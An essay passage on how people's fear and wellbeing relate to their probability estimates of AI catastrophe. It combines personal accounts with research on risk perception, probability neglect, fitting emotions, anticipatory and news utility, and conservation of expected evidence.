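Luisa Rodriguez said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that she felt a high when she first became convinced that existential risks, including AI, were real. She felt she had learned something important and true, and that it gave her the chance to do high-stakes work that few others took seriously. She also enjoyed the ideas themselves, almost like good science fiction, and felt awkward about that. Spencer Greenberg thought such reactions were very common. In his view, people are drawn to special knowledge about the fate of the world, and it can give them a sense of meaning and a community.

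Besides changing her mind about the size of the danger, Rodriguez had come to believe that few people were working on these problems and that things could get much better. Both beliefs are encouraging to someone who wants to do something important. The content writer had learned of a similar danger but believed that she didn't know enough mathematics to work on it and wasn't well known enough to warn anyone. Their reactions may therefore have differed more because of what each thought she could do than because of how likely each thought catastrophe was.

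The excitement may not last either. Rodriguez's therapists say such a high can turn into a constant state of low-grade emergency. If they are right, a researcher who surveyed newcomers after a week could conclude that learning about existential risk is good for people, but reach the opposite conclusion after two years.

### When the feeling stays the same

In April 2023, Sarah Constantin wrote a post called "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer", arguing mainly that existing methods were not on track to produce whatever makes human intelligence special. She later withdrew that argument in *Rethinking AI*. She now expected the industry to build minds as intelligent as ours eventually, and admitted that she had seriously underrated its willingness to fund ambitious ideas. But she wrote, "On an emotional level, I'm still not worried".

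She gave no probability of catastrophe, and hers may not have risen by much. She still doubted that AI could master the physical world without experimenting in it, or that current models had real goals, and she didn't know what to expect once human-level AI existed. Suppose someone in her position had raised their estimate of the chance of human-level AI from 30% to 90%, while still putting the chance that it would then cause a catastrophe at 5%. Their p(doom) would have risen from 1.5% to 4.5%, which is still fairly low, so their calm would not be especially puzzling even though they had given up their main argument.

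Feelings can also lag behind beliefs. In the summer of 2018, a member of London's effective altruism community listened to Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence while cycling around a park. Bostrom seemed to think the risk was very high. The cyclist felt vaguely uncomfortable but was more worried about sunburn. Several weeks later the danger felt like a storm closing in, and by early 2023 the cyclist was waking most mornings with a sense of doom. The video maker found Yudkowsky's arguments convincing in 2022, but they didn't feel very real, and the video maker only became frightened four years later. Either of them would have seemed unmoved by the arguments if asked too early.

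Many people don't mention mood when they describe changing their minds about AI risk. In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti (2026) describes going from "optimistic and excited" about AI to "extremely concerned". The essay consists almost entirely of reasons, such as AI systems becoming harder to understand and people handing over more of their thinking to them. Readers can't tell from it how the change affected Borretti's wellbeing. Borretti describes part of the change as a slow build-up of small pieces of evidence, so there would be no single day on which to notice a change in mood.

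### When people grow calmer without lowering their estimate

One commenter on an online forum read a pessimistic essay by Yudkowsky at 21 and spent nearly a year burned out, crying at night at the thought of superintelligent machines taking away everyone they loved. At 24 the commenter was working on AI safety and felt much calmer, with only flashes of the old terror. The commenter, who stressed that they did not dismiss the risk, was writing for readers still in that kind of distress.

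The commenter didn't give a p(doom) for either age, so that one remark is the only evidence that it stayed the same. Other beliefs may well have changed. The commenter now thought that a civilization's existence had meaning even if AI destroyed it, that something of humanity would probably live on in the systems that replaced it, and that survival would bring enormous abundance. Someone who believes these things can think catastrophe is just as likely as before but find the prospect less terrible. Having a rewarding job in the field and getting through their early twenties may also have helped.

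The London cyclist's acquaintance is a simpler case. In 2021 he was a PhD student in machine learning whose colleagues treated his fears as science fiction. He felt lonely and a bit crazy, and was horrified that AI was going to kill him. A year later he had left the PhD and felt much better, though he still thought AI would probably kill him. Leaving took him away from the colleagues who dismissed his fears, but also from the PhD, which can be enough on its own to make someone miserable.

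### When the estimate falls

Young (2025) reports in *My AI Vibes are Shifting* that his p(doom) fell from 5% to perhaps 1% over a couple of years. He thought that AI revenue was spreading across more companies, which should make them easier to govern, and that growing public dislike of AI would make it easier to slow down. His odds went from 1:19 to 1:99, and evidence strong enough to justify that change would take someone who started at 50% down to about 16%. However, Young described both figures as "vibes" and wrote the post in about half an hour.

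All he said about his feelings was that he was "a bit less worried", and even this could mean only that he judged the risk to be smaller. Nothing in the post suggests that the 5% had been making him unhappy, so there may have been no distress for the argument to relieve.

Richard Smith, a professor who was writing a book on AI and human extinction, described relief. In *(Somewhat) More Optimistic*, Smith (2026) recalls having been "depressed as hell" in December 2025, as each new piece of evidence seemed more damning than the last. He ranted about the end of days to strangers at his brother's birthday party. A risk analyst working with his co-author had calculated a 12.8% chance of extinction by 2070, but to Smith catastrophe seemed inevitable.

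Around mid-February he began to feel more hopeful. Nothing specific had happened, and it bothered him that he couldn't explain the change. In March he read researchers who doubt that AI will transform the world quickly and others who think it may be possible to make advanced AI safe. He wrote that the doubters were part of what comforted him. These arguments may have helped sustain his better mood, but he read them too late for them to have started it. He also admitted that he might be choosing to find hope, and he still wanted AI development paused or stopped. He didn't give a new probability.

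In 2018 the London cyclist had got some relief directly from an argument. A friend said that experts expected really powerful AI to be at least 40 years away, which left plenty of time to prepare. The cyclist was "not totally reassured" but felt the danger recede a little. The claim was about timing, and the relief didn't last as AI progressed over the next few years.

Lowering one's estimate of the risk could also bring a loss. Someone who has built a career and a circle of friends around preventing catastrophe may find that the work no longer seems to matter and that they have less to talk about with those friends. Young and Smith don't report this, and detailed first-person accounts of it seem to be very scarce. It could still be common, because people who leave a movement have little reason to post about it on the movement's forum, and those who stay may prefer not to tell their colleagues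 that they now doubt the point of their jobs.

There is some evidence that people fear this loss in advance. One member of the effective altruism community wrote that they were anxious at first because the movement appealed to them but its concern with AI seemed weird. After reading two books and taking a course on the subject, they noticed they were afraid of concluding that AI risk didn't matter, so they didn't really want to decide.

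### What personal accounts can establish

One believable account is enough to show that a reaction occurs. Rodriguez's shows that becoming convinced of a grave danger doesn't always make people miserable straight away, and the former PhD student's shows that a person can feel much better while still expecting AI to kill him. Even a hundred such accounts would not show how common either reaction is, because the people who write them are not typical. Someone who read about extinction and wasn't troubled has little reason to post about it, and someone too frightened to read more about AI probably won't post either. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people in AI safety are unusually able to face reminders of death and keep functioning, which would make them a poor guide to how other people react.

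People's reasons for writing also affect what they report. The content writer was asking for help, which she probably wouldn't have done if she felt fine. Someone replied to assure her that many people had gone through similar things, but people with similar experiences were also the most likely to reply. The 24-year-old wanted to comfort frightened readers, and so had a reason to stress how bad things had been and how much better they had become.

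Accounts of events long past are also harder to trust because people partly reconstruct their old moods from how they feel now and what they think they must have felt. A person who is calm today may remember the terror as worse than it was, or may have forgotten that it was already fading before the event that supposedly ended it. The London cyclist cautioned that their own memory was "so so". The content writer, by contrast, was describing what she felt that week, but her account ends there and doesn't show how long the distress lasted.

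Even people describing how they feel now can be unsure what is affecting them. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, the blogger Noahpinion wrote that he had become much more worried since 2023, and that the thought of someone using AI to design deadly viruses was keeping him up at night. But when readers asked why an earlier post had been so gloomy, his simple answer was that he had been in a worse mood because his rabbit was sick. He had long expected something to replace humanity eventually, and that week he wrote about it more darkly than usual.

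The London cyclist had several possible explanations for the sense of doom in February 2023: rapid progress in AI, reading many posts about how soon catastrophe might come, the dark and cold of midwinter, a general tendency towards anxiety, and a project whose funding was about to run out. Only a record of moods and estimates kept from the beginning could have helped to separate these, and the cyclist, like nearly everyone else who has written about this, didn't have one.

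## How far fear follows probability, and how far it should

People's fear often doesn't match their estimate of the risk. The London cyclist who listened to a book on the dangers of superintelligence was more worried about sunburn, while the content writer who read that researchers' median estimate was about 5% kept searching for something more reassuring. Psychologists have tested explanations for such mismatches, mostly using electric shocks, small sums of money and the side effects of medicines. Nobody appears to have tested these explanations on people whose p(doom) has changed, so applying them to AI means making predictions.

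### Judging a risk and feeling it

Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, proposed that people respond to a risk in two ways. They judge it, mostly by how likely and how bad the outcome is, and they feel something about it, such as fear or dread. Each response influences the other, but feelings also depend on things that matter little to the judgement, including how vividly a person can picture the outcome and how soon it might come. Someone can therefore know that driving is more dangerous than flying and still be afraid only on the plane.

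Vividness can even override logic. In one study that Loewenstein and colleagues review, people would pay more for flight insurance covering death from "terrorist acts" than for insurance covering death from "all possible causes", although the broader policy also covers terrorism. The phrase "terrorist acts" brings a picture to mind in a way that "all possible causes" does not.

Fear also tends to grow as a danger gets closer, even if the danger is no more likely or severe than before. In a 1971 experiment, people who expected a strong electric shock in 12 minutes had a lower average heart rate than those who expected it in 3 or 6. In another study, nine students agreed to tell a joke in front of a class a week later in return for a dollar. When the day came, six of them backed out, though they had presumably known all along how embarrassing a bad joke would be. None of the 49 students who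 had refused changed their minds.

What risk researchers call dread includes lack of control, fearful feelings and the potential for catastrophe, and the risk of an AI catastrophe seems to involve all three. But people learn to fear snakes and heights much more easily than cars and cigarettes, even when they know the risk figures. People who know about the danger from AI only through arguments about machine learning may likewise feel little fear, even if they accept the arguments.

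Probability seems to have a weak effect on feelings. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest this is because people react to mental images, and the image of an outcome looks much the same however likely the outcome is. Someone who daydreams about winning the lottery pictures the same house whether the odds are one in 10,000 or one in 10 million.

Several experiments from around the early 1970s tested this with real shocks. Participants sat through a countdown knowing how strong a shock they might receive at the end and how likely it was. The stronger the shock they expected, the more their heart rate and skin conductance changed. The stated probability made no difference unless it was zero. These experiments come closer than most to measuring fear itself, but they measured physical reactions to a shock that might be moments away. Someone thinking about what AI might do by 2040 could be more sensitive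 to the probability.

A study of risky investments measured worry more directly. The probability of a loss affected the prices people would pay, but it had much less effect on how worried they said they would be while waiting for the result. The effect on worry was not statistically significant, though a modest effect is still possible.

### The electric-shock experiment and later tests

In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) argued that people become less sensitive to probability when an outcome arouses strong feelings. People said they would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid a short, painful electric shock, they said they would pay $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%, so a 99-fold increase in probability raised the price by less than half. If $10 was the right price at 99%, a price proportional to probability would have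 been about 10 cents at 1%.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this tendency in *Probability Neglect* (2002), which argued that people feeling strong emotions focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is. He was writing a year after the September 11 attacks, when some Americans had stopped flying and bought gas masks. He thought probability still affects people, but far less than standard theories of rational choice predict. Probability neglect can also lead people to treat a real risk as if it didn't exist, so it could explain some people's indifference to AI risk as well as other people's terror.

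Later tests have given mixed results. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* also reported an experiment in which 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favorite movie star. When they imagined being certain to get whichever they chose, 35% preferred the kiss. When they imagined only a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did, as if the low odds mattered less for a kiss than for money. FORRT's atlas of replications records one attempt to repeat the paper's findings, which failed. Among its 7,218 participants, 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction. But the attempt repeated only the kiss experiment, so it didn't directly test the findings about shocks.

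Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007), in *A shocking experiment*, used real shocks. They had 37 people lie in a brain scanner with electrodes on one foot and make 60 choices, such as between a one-in-six chance of a strong shock and a one-in-three chance of a weaker one. From these choices, the researchers estimated how each person weighted probabilities, using a standard formula in which a probability *p* receives the weight

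w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

If γ (gamma) is 1, people don't distort probabilities. The further it falls below 1, the more they overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. The median for shocks was 0.685. Earlier studies found 0.69 and 0.70 for hypothetical losses of money, so people seemed to distort the probability of pain about as much as that of losing money. With γ at 0.685, people treat a 1% chance as if it were about 4%, and a 99% chance as if it were about 94%. They would pay roughly 23 times as much to avoid a 99% chance of a shock as to avoid a 1% chance, whereas Rottenstreich and Hsee's participants would pay less than one and a half times as much. However, the lowest probability Berns and colleagues tested was one in six, so their results don't show directly how people treat 1%.

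Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, found more support for probability neglect. They first asked 82 students how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects of a medicine, from fatigue to memory loss. The students then chose between medicines with different side effects, and between gambles that replaced each side effect with the sum they had named. If a student valued avoiding fever at 15 Swiss francs and avoiding diarrhea at 20, a 15% chance of fever was an expected loss of 2.25 francs, and a 10% chance of diarrhea an expected loss of 2. Someone who weighs probabilities would tend to risk diarrhea, but someone who considers only the worst outcome would risk fever.

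If the students had treated side effects like their price in money, they would have chosen the same way both times, but they did so in only 55% of cases. The great majority made choices about money that fitted a formula weighing probabilities. Many more students fitted the simple rule of avoiding the worst outcome, whatever its probability, when choosing between side effects than when choosing between sums of money.

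Strong feelings may not be the reason, because the students expected to be only slightly more upset by the side effects than by losing the money, with average ratings of 6.3 and 5.7 out of 10. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov, in *Valuing Money and Things* (2010), suggest instead that people can easily multiply a sum of money by a probability but can't do the same with a headache. Suter and colleagues tested this by showing half of the students the price next to each side effect, which made no difference. The students may have ignored the prices, though, and nobody can put a convincing price on human extinction. People might therefore give little attention to the probability of an AI catastrophe even if they felt calm about it.

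Most of these experiments measured choices, not feelings. They are good evidence that people overweight small risks, but much weaker evidence that people react almost identically to a 1% chance and a 99% chance.

### What a person can do about the threat

In *Stress, Appraisal, and Coping* (1984), Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman explained stress by how people judge what is at stake, such as whether something threatens them or people they love, and what they can do about it, including whether they have the skills, money, time and help to cope. People feel stress when they judge that a situation's demands strain or exceed their resources. They revise both judgements as things change, so a person can become calmer because the threat has shrunk or because they have found something to do about it.

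On this account, a person with a higher p(doom) may be less distressed. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% whatever anyone does. Another puts it at 60% if governments do nothing and 20% if they adopt the rules she is helping to draft, and she thinks the two cases are equally likely. Her overall estimate is 40%, but she can see a way to help lower it. Luisa Rodriguez's early high and the content writer's distress fit this pattern.

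However, people who think their efforts could make a difference may feel guilty whenever they rest, as Rodriguez did about vacations. It is also hard to show that a sense of control keeps people calm, because anxiety may lead people to judge themselves helpless. Lazarus and Folkman also described ways of coping that change how a person feels about a threat without changing the threat itself, such as looking for meaning in it or turning one's attention elsewhere.

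### Predictions for AI

If fear followed probability exactly, someone whose p(doom) fell from 5% to 1% would lose four fifths of their fear, because the expected loss would fall by four fifths. An increase from 0% to 1% would add as much fear as an increase from 30% to 31%. The table compares this with fear that followed the weights Berns and colleagues found, or the amounts people would pay to avoid a shock in Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiment. Those amounts are known only for 1% and 99%, so the table uses a straight line between them.

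| Change in p(doom) | Fear proportional to probability | Fear following Berns and colleagues' weights | Fear following Rottenstreich and Hsee's shock prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 5% to 1% | Falls by 80% | Falls by 64% | Falls by 2% |
| From 0% to 1%, compared with 30% to 31% | Same increase | About 6 times the increase | Over 200 times the increase |

The 2% figure rests on more doubtful evidence, and even the 64% figure assumes that fear responds to probability the way choices about shocks do. But all the evidence suggests that people would get less relief from a fall to 1% than they would if fear fell in proportion to probability.

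An argument that undermines a frightening scenario may bring more relief, though, than a statistic that lowers someone's estimate by the same amount or more. Suppose someone lies awake picturing an AI copying itself across the internet, then learns of a convincing reason why that wouldn't work. Their p(doom) might fall only from 5% to 4%, yet the picture would frighten them much less. If they had instead read that a panel of experts had a median estimate of 1%, their own might have fallen much further while the picture stayed as vivid as ever.

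People who had never taken the idea seriously will probably react especially strongly when they first do. Before Jacob Coxon's post in September 2026, many readers presumably gave no thought to extinction by AI, and may have felt as if its probability were zero. Some evidence suggests that people care most about changes in risk to or from zero. In a 1987 study, shoppers would pay considerably more to reduce the risk of poisoning from an insect spray from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, although the second reduction prevents twice as many poisonings.

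This makes it hard for people to argue themselves out of their fear. In a passage Sunstein quotes, John Weingart, who spent years trying to find a site for radioactive waste in New Jersey, wrote that for people inclined to worry, "degrees of unlikeliness seem to provide no comfort" unless someone can prove that harm is impossible. No honest argument could bring p(doom) to zero, so someone who needs that before they can relax will still be worried after reading every good argument for optimism.

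Fear should also change when p(doom) does not. Someone might put the chance of catastrophe this century at 20% and come to believe that, if it happens, it will happen by 2032. Their p(doom) is the same, but a nearer danger should be more frightening. They would also have good reason to be more upset, because they would stand to lose more years of life. However, the UC Merced experiment on AI did not support the prediction that nearer dangers are more frightening, as people were not significantly more alarmed by job losses in 2026 than in 2060. The shock studies compared waits of a few minutes, whereas two dates years away may feel equally remote.

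A vivid scenario would probably also frighten people more than a dry summary that gives the same probability. Johanna's frightening article also raised readers' estimates of the risk, so it doesn't show whether vividness alone increases fear. Researchers could test this better by recruiting people who already have firm views, giving half of them a story and the other half a summary, and comparing fear between the two groups among those whose p(doom) stayed the same.

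### Should fear be proportional to the risk?

Calling fear of a 1% risk excessive assumes that there is a right amount of fear. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez asked Spencer Greenberg "how much anxiety is the right amount of anxiety?" She suspected that existential risks deserve more worry than people give them.

One natural answer is that fear should be proportional to credence multiplied by stakes. The argument for it has four premises:

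1. To fear something is to experience it as dangerous.
2. An emotion is fitting only if it represents its object correctly, which includes being as strong as the object deserves.
3. How dangerous something is depends on how likely it is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, multiplied together.
4. People can't see the true probability and have to go by their own credence.

If all four are true, someone whose p(doom) falls from 5% to 1% ought to lose four fifths of their fear, and if they barely feel better, they are making a mistake. Sunstein relies on something close to this when he writes that it isn't fully rational to treat a 1% chance of harm as nearly equivalent to a 99% chance.

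The premise about fitting emotions has respectable support from Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson's *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), which points out that an emotion can fail to fit in two ways. It can be the wrong kind of response, as when someone fears a harmless spider, or the right kind but the wrong size, as when someone is terrified of a mild wasp sting. Fear can therefore be too large or too small, but it doesn't follow that fear should double whenever the expected loss doubles.

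### What extinction does to the argument

Setting fear in proportion to probability times stakes gives sensible results for wasps and traffic, but not for extinction. About 8 billion people are alive. A one-in-a-million chance of killing them all is an expected loss of 8,000 lives, so by this rule someone who believes in that chance should be as frightened as someone certain that a disaster is about to kill 8,000 people. At 1%, the expected loss is 80 million lives, comparable to the death toll of the Second World War. If the people who would have lived in future centuries count too, the stakes could be millions of times larger, and even an extremely small probability would call for terror.

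No one can feel that much fear, and adding an upper limit makes the argument weaker. Suppose nobody can be more frightened than someone who knows that 8,000 people are about to die. Then everyone who puts the chance of extinction above one in a million should already be as frightened as possible. A fall from 5% to 1% should bring no relief, because both warrant maximum fear, so the argument would imply the same probability neglect it was meant to show is a mistake.

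Perhaps fear should instead grow more slowly than the expected loss, as loudness grows more slowly than the energy of a sound. In *Music, pandas, and muggers*, Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) found that people who value things by feeling respond fairly little to how much is at stake, while people who calculate respond more evenly to each increase. Suppose fear should rise by one step each time expected deaths grow tenfold. A p(doom) of 5% means 400 million expected deaths, or 8.6 steps, and 1% means 80 million, or 7.9 steps. Someone whose estimate fell from 5% to 1% should then feel only about 8% less afraid. This rule avoids extreme terror, but it also implies that even very large changes of mind should barely affect how people feel.

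The most plausible fix is to cap the stakes before multiplying them by the probability. On this view, extinction and the death of one's child are both about as bad as anything a person can fear. Certainty of either would justify the most intense fear, a 50% chance half as much, and a one-in-a-million chance almost none. If the probability fell from 5% to 1%, the justified fear would again fall by four fifths.

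Accepting this means giving up the idea that fear should match the importance of a problem. Preventing a 1% chance of extinction could be worth an entire career, because all 8 billion lives count in full in deciding what to do, but the same 1% would justify only slight fear. Someone who works on AI safety every day without much dread would have both the right priorities and the right amount of fear.

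Another way to limit the stakes is to count only the danger to oneself, though this leaves out much of what people who fear extinction are afraid of. A 30-year-old in a rich country already has a 1% to 2% chance of dying within ten years from ordinary causes, and most people that age rarely think about it. If AI adds another 1%, fear for their own life should increase by no more than a similar amount. But an AI catastrophe would also kill their family and friends and end everything they hoped would outlast them, and people who fear extinction often mention these losses first.

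### A fitting fear can still be harmful

D'Arms and Jacobson warned against concluding that an emotion doesn't fit because feeling it would be wrong or unhelpful. A cruel joke can be funny even if nobody should laugh at it. Similarly, someone who tells a frightened friend that worrying won't help may be right, but that is no reason to think the danger is small. Even if the danger is great, it doesn't follow that the friend should keep worrying, because fitting fear can still ruin a person's life.

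Greenberg replied to Rodriguez by discussing how useful anxiety is, without saying how much would be proportionate to the chance of extinction. He warned against constant vigilance and compared people in the field to Olympic athletes, who need rest even if winning is all they care about. If he is right, people who want to prevent a catastrophe have a reason to be less afraid than the danger might warrant.

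Fear has mixed effects on behavior even in simpler cases. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a 1960s study in which visitors to a state fair watched films about smoking and lung cancer. Those who saw the most frightening film cut down more on smoking but were less willing to have a chest X-ray, which could have shown whether they already had cancer. Similarly, a frightened person might donate to an AI safety organization but stop reading about whether its work is succeeding.

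### Anxiety as a response to uncertainty

Charlie Kurth, a philosopher, argues in *The Anxious Mind* (2018) that anxiety is a response to uncertainty about a possible threat or a difficult decision, while fear is a response to a danger that seems clear. Anxiety makes people cautious and leads them to look for information and think about what to do, which is often valuable. If Kurth is right, anxiety doesn't have to rise and fall with p(doom) to be fitting.

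One person has thought the question through and settled on 40%. Another has heard credible estimates of 5% and 75%, can't tell which to believe, and gives them equal weight. Both have a credence of 40%, but on Kurth's account the undecided person has more to be anxious about, because they still have to work out what to think. Reaching a firm view could calm them even if their estimate ended up somewhat above 40%. Something like this may have happened to the video maker who found it calming to conclude that a loss of control was the default outcome.

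The account also explains how useful anxiety can go wrong. The content writer's anxiety led her to look for information, as it should, but the experts disagreed and each new estimate left her as uncertain as before. When more reading can't settle a question, anxiety keeps people searching long after the search has stopped helping. They may still need to decide what to do with their lives, and anxiety about that could be more productive.

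Uncertainty about p(doom) doesn't fully justify probability neglect. Sunstein allows in a footnote that people who can't assign probabilities to outcomes might do well to focus on the worst case. Since there is no agreed way to calculate p(doom), someone could argue that the difference between 5% and 1% is meaningless and that only the possibility of extinction matters. That goes too far, because most people can at least say that they find a catastrophe more likely than a giant asteroid strike this decade, or less likely than not. And if they considered only the worst case, they would have no way to decide which of the many conceivable ways for humanity to end should trouble them.

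### Fear that fades while the danger remains

Berislav Marušić wrote about a related puzzle in *Do Reasons Expire?* (2018). After his mother died suddenly, his grief began to fade sooner than he had expected. He grieved because she had died, and that was still true months later. If grief was the right response to her death, it is hard to see why less grief should be right later. Yet it also seems wrong to say that everyone who recovers from a loss is making a mistake.

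Marušić was not satisfied by the reply that people need to get on with their lives. That need is a good reason to want one's grief to end, but it concerns the person grieving, while grief is about the person who died. It doesn't help to say that grief is a process that ends once it has served its purpose, because the loss is no smaller when the process ends. He thought that people could understand why grief fades, but could not fully reconcile this with their reasons for grieving.

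The same puzzle arises for someone who has believed for three years that there is a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe and is no longer afraid, even though the danger is no smaller. But if fading grief isn't a mistake, fading fear may not be one either.

When grief fades, a person loses no chance of preventing the death, because it has already happened. But someone who stops fearing an AI catastrophe may also stop trying to prevent it, even if the danger is unchanged. This suggests that people can let their fear fade more safely if they have already turned it into habits or plans that don't depend on it.

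### Is a calm person at 50% making a mistake?

The engineer from the beginning, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 50%, sleeps well and is saving for a house. One reason to think she is making a mistake is that she would presumably be terrified if a doctor told her that her daughter had a 50% chance of dying from an illness. Her friends would find it disturbing if she weren't. An AI catastrophe could kill her daughter too, along with everyone else's children. She may be calm because she has accepted the 50% as an answer to an interesting question without taking in what a catastrophe would mean.

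There is also some evidence that people need feelings to act on what they know. Antonio Damasio and his colleagues ran a card game in which some decks paid more per card but carried occasional losses large enough to make them a bad bet. Players with damage to the front of the brain understood the game and wanted to win, yet returned to the risky decks soon after each loss and often went bankrupt. Unlike other players, they showed no rise in skin conductance before drawing from those decks. Someone who felt nothing about AI risk might likewise understand the danger and fail to act on it. However, Loewenstein and colleagues note that the fearless players would have done better than everyone else if the risky decks had been the better bet.

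The comparison with a sick child also ignores when the catastrophe might happen. A 50% chance spread evenly over the rest of the century is a little under 1% a year, and at those odds it makes sense to save for a house and sleep at night. If the engineer expected the same 50% within five years, the risk would be about 13% a year, and it would be much harder to understand why she was living as before.

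Even then, an emotion may be fitting without being required. Someone who doesn't laugh at a funny joke the tenth time they hear it isn't making a mistake. The engineer believes the danger is grave, wants it reduced and spends her working life on the problem. It isn't clear what fear would add to her understanding, and it might make her worse at her job.

Whether she has made a mistake therefore depends more on whether her 50% estimate affects how she lives than on how she feels. If she would work on something else at 5%, follows the news that bears on her estimate and has thought about what a bad decade would mean for her family, she has taken the danger seriously without being afraid. If she would live the same way at 5%, she may not believe the number she gives. Her brother, who lies awake over his 2%, may fully understand the stakes, but his fear is too strong for that probability on any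 view that fear should be proportionate, and it would be harming him even if it were fitting.

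## Good news, bad news and the cost of changing one's estimate

Neither the engineer at 50% nor her brother at 2% has changed their estimate for some time. Someone whose estimate has just changed may also react to the change itself. Learning that a danger is greater than one thought, for example, can hurt in a way that having known it for years does not. Economists model the feeling of holding a belief separately from the feeling of changing it. They had investors and medical patients in mind, but the arithmetic works just as well for p(doom). It implies that even balanced news about AI could make people slightly unhappier on average.

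### The level of an estimate and the change in it

*Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extended the standard theory of choice to people who have feelings about an outcome before they know what it will be. Anticipatory utility is the pleasure or pain that someone feels now because of what they expect later. It depends on how likely they think an outcome is, so a person who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 40% feels worse than they would at 10%, for as long as their estimate stays at 40%.

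Kőszegi and Rabin (2009), in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, proposed that people feel gains and losses when their expectations change, an idea now known as news utility. In one of their examples, a woman has a 50% chance of spending 100 minutes with Johnny Depp and otherwise won't meet him. If her chance falls to 40%, she feels a loss equal to a 10% chance of losing 100 minutes, though she hasn't yet missed anything. By the next period, she takes the new odds for granted and no longer feels the loss.

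Kőszegi and Rabin also assumed that bad news hurts more than equally good news pleases, by a factor λ (lambda) greater than 1. If λ is 2 and each percentage-point fall in p(doom) brings one unit of pleasure, then a 10-point fall brings 10 units of pleasure and a 10-point rise brings 20 units of displeasure.

The two models differ most in how long an update affects wellbeing. When Young's p(doom) fell from 5% to perhaps 1%, he would have felt 4 units of relief once under news utility, and a little better every day afterwards under anticipatory utility. Both effects could occur in the same person.

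In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, news can also matter less when it concerns something further in the future. They guessed that this drop is steep at first and then levels off, so bad news about something 117 days away feels much like bad news about something 116 days away. They had almost no evidence for this, but it would fit the UC Merced experiment, where the date of the job losses made no clear difference.

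### Ending where one began

Someone at 10% reads an alarming paper and goes up to 30%, then learns that the paper contained a mistake and returns to 10%. With λ at 2, the rise lowers their wellbeing by 40 units and the fall raises it by 20, so they end up 20 units worse off with the same belief as before. In the anticipatory model, the harm would depend on how long they spent at 30%, ranging from almost none for an hour to a great deal for a year.

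This may partly explain what happened to the content writer who spent her free time looking up other people's p(doom) figures. If 30 such figures had moved her estimate by 10 points each, half of them up and half down, the upward moves would have lowered her wellbeing by 300 units, the downward moves would have raised it by 150, and she would have learned very little.

News utility also implies that reading a report can lower a person's expected wellbeing even when the report will probably bring good news. Suppose a person's estimate is 10%, and a report has a 1/4 chance of raising it to 25% and a 3/4 chance of lowering it to 5%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is still 10%. A 15-point rise loses 2 units per point, or 30 units, and a 1/4 chance of that contributes −7.5. A 5-point fall gains 1 unit per point, or 5 units, and a 3/4 chance of that contributes 3.75. Expected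 news utility is therefore −7.5 + 3.75 = −3.75.

The same holds for any news that leaves the average estimate unchanged. The possible rises and falls, weighted by their probabilities, must then be equal (3.75 points each in this case). Since a rise hurts more than an equal fall helps, the person loses on average. If λ were exactly 1, the average loss would be zero.

Anticipatory utility doesn't lead to this conclusion. If dread is proportional to credence, the report makes no difference on average, because the average credence stays at 10%. If dread instead follows the weights that Berns and colleagues found for electric shocks, a 10% chance counts as about 17%, a 25% chance as 29% and a 5% chance as 11%. The average after reading is about 16%, so the report would slightly reduce dread on average. The two models can therefore differ on whether someone who cares only about their feelings should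 open the report.

### Why nobody should expect to become more worried on balance

The average stayed at 10% for the same reason as in the earlier example of 100 possible futures. Before seeing the evidence, a person should expect their credence to stay the same on average, a rule called conservation of expected evidence. Someone who expected to reach 15% on average would already have a reason to be at 15%.

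The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this rule to AI in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He noticed that people who weren't worried became much more worried each time a better model came out. That makes sense if the progress surprised them. But someone who already expects AI to improve quickly shouldn't expect that improvement to raise their estimate of the risk.

A person can still often predict the direction of an update. In Carlsmith's example, a reader about to open the newspaper is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election. The reader's credence will almost certainly rise by one point, but there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the expected change is zero.

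Another of his examples concerns GPT-6, which was still hypothetical at the time. Suppose someone is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart", and would put p(doom) at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their p(doom) should already be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But before the model is released, the possibility that it will be scary smart may not feel very frightening. If they guess that their p(doom) would be only 20% in that case, their current estimate comes to 18%, and they jump to 50% when the model comes out and is scary smart.

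Such a person could lose money. They might agree now to sell a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if catastrophe happens, with the sale going through only if GPT-6 turns out to be scary. They expect the ticket to be worth $20 in that case, so it looks like a good deal. When the time comes they think it is worth $50 and have to hand it over for $30. (Collecting on the ticket would admittedly be difficult.)

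Carlsmith thought he had made this kind of mistake himself. In an earlier report he had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%, which implied a risk of about 8% if such systems existed. When he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant, and decided that 5% had been too low.

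The rule also limits how far anyone can expect their worry to grow. The chance that a credence will ever double should be at most 50%, and the chance that it will grow tenfold at most 10%, since otherwise the average future credence would be higher than the present one. Someone who puts p(doom) at 1% should therefore be at least 90% sure that they will never reach 10%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% certain of catastrophe should think there is at most a 1% chance of ever coming down to 99%.

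Within these limits, a person can reasonably expect most of their news to be bad. In an example Carlsmith got from the researcher Katja Grace, someone in a boat is 80% sure there is a waterfall ahead. If there is, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream, they will see a sign only if there is no waterfall. There is an 80% chance that they will see no sign and their risk will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that they will see one and their risk will drop to zero.

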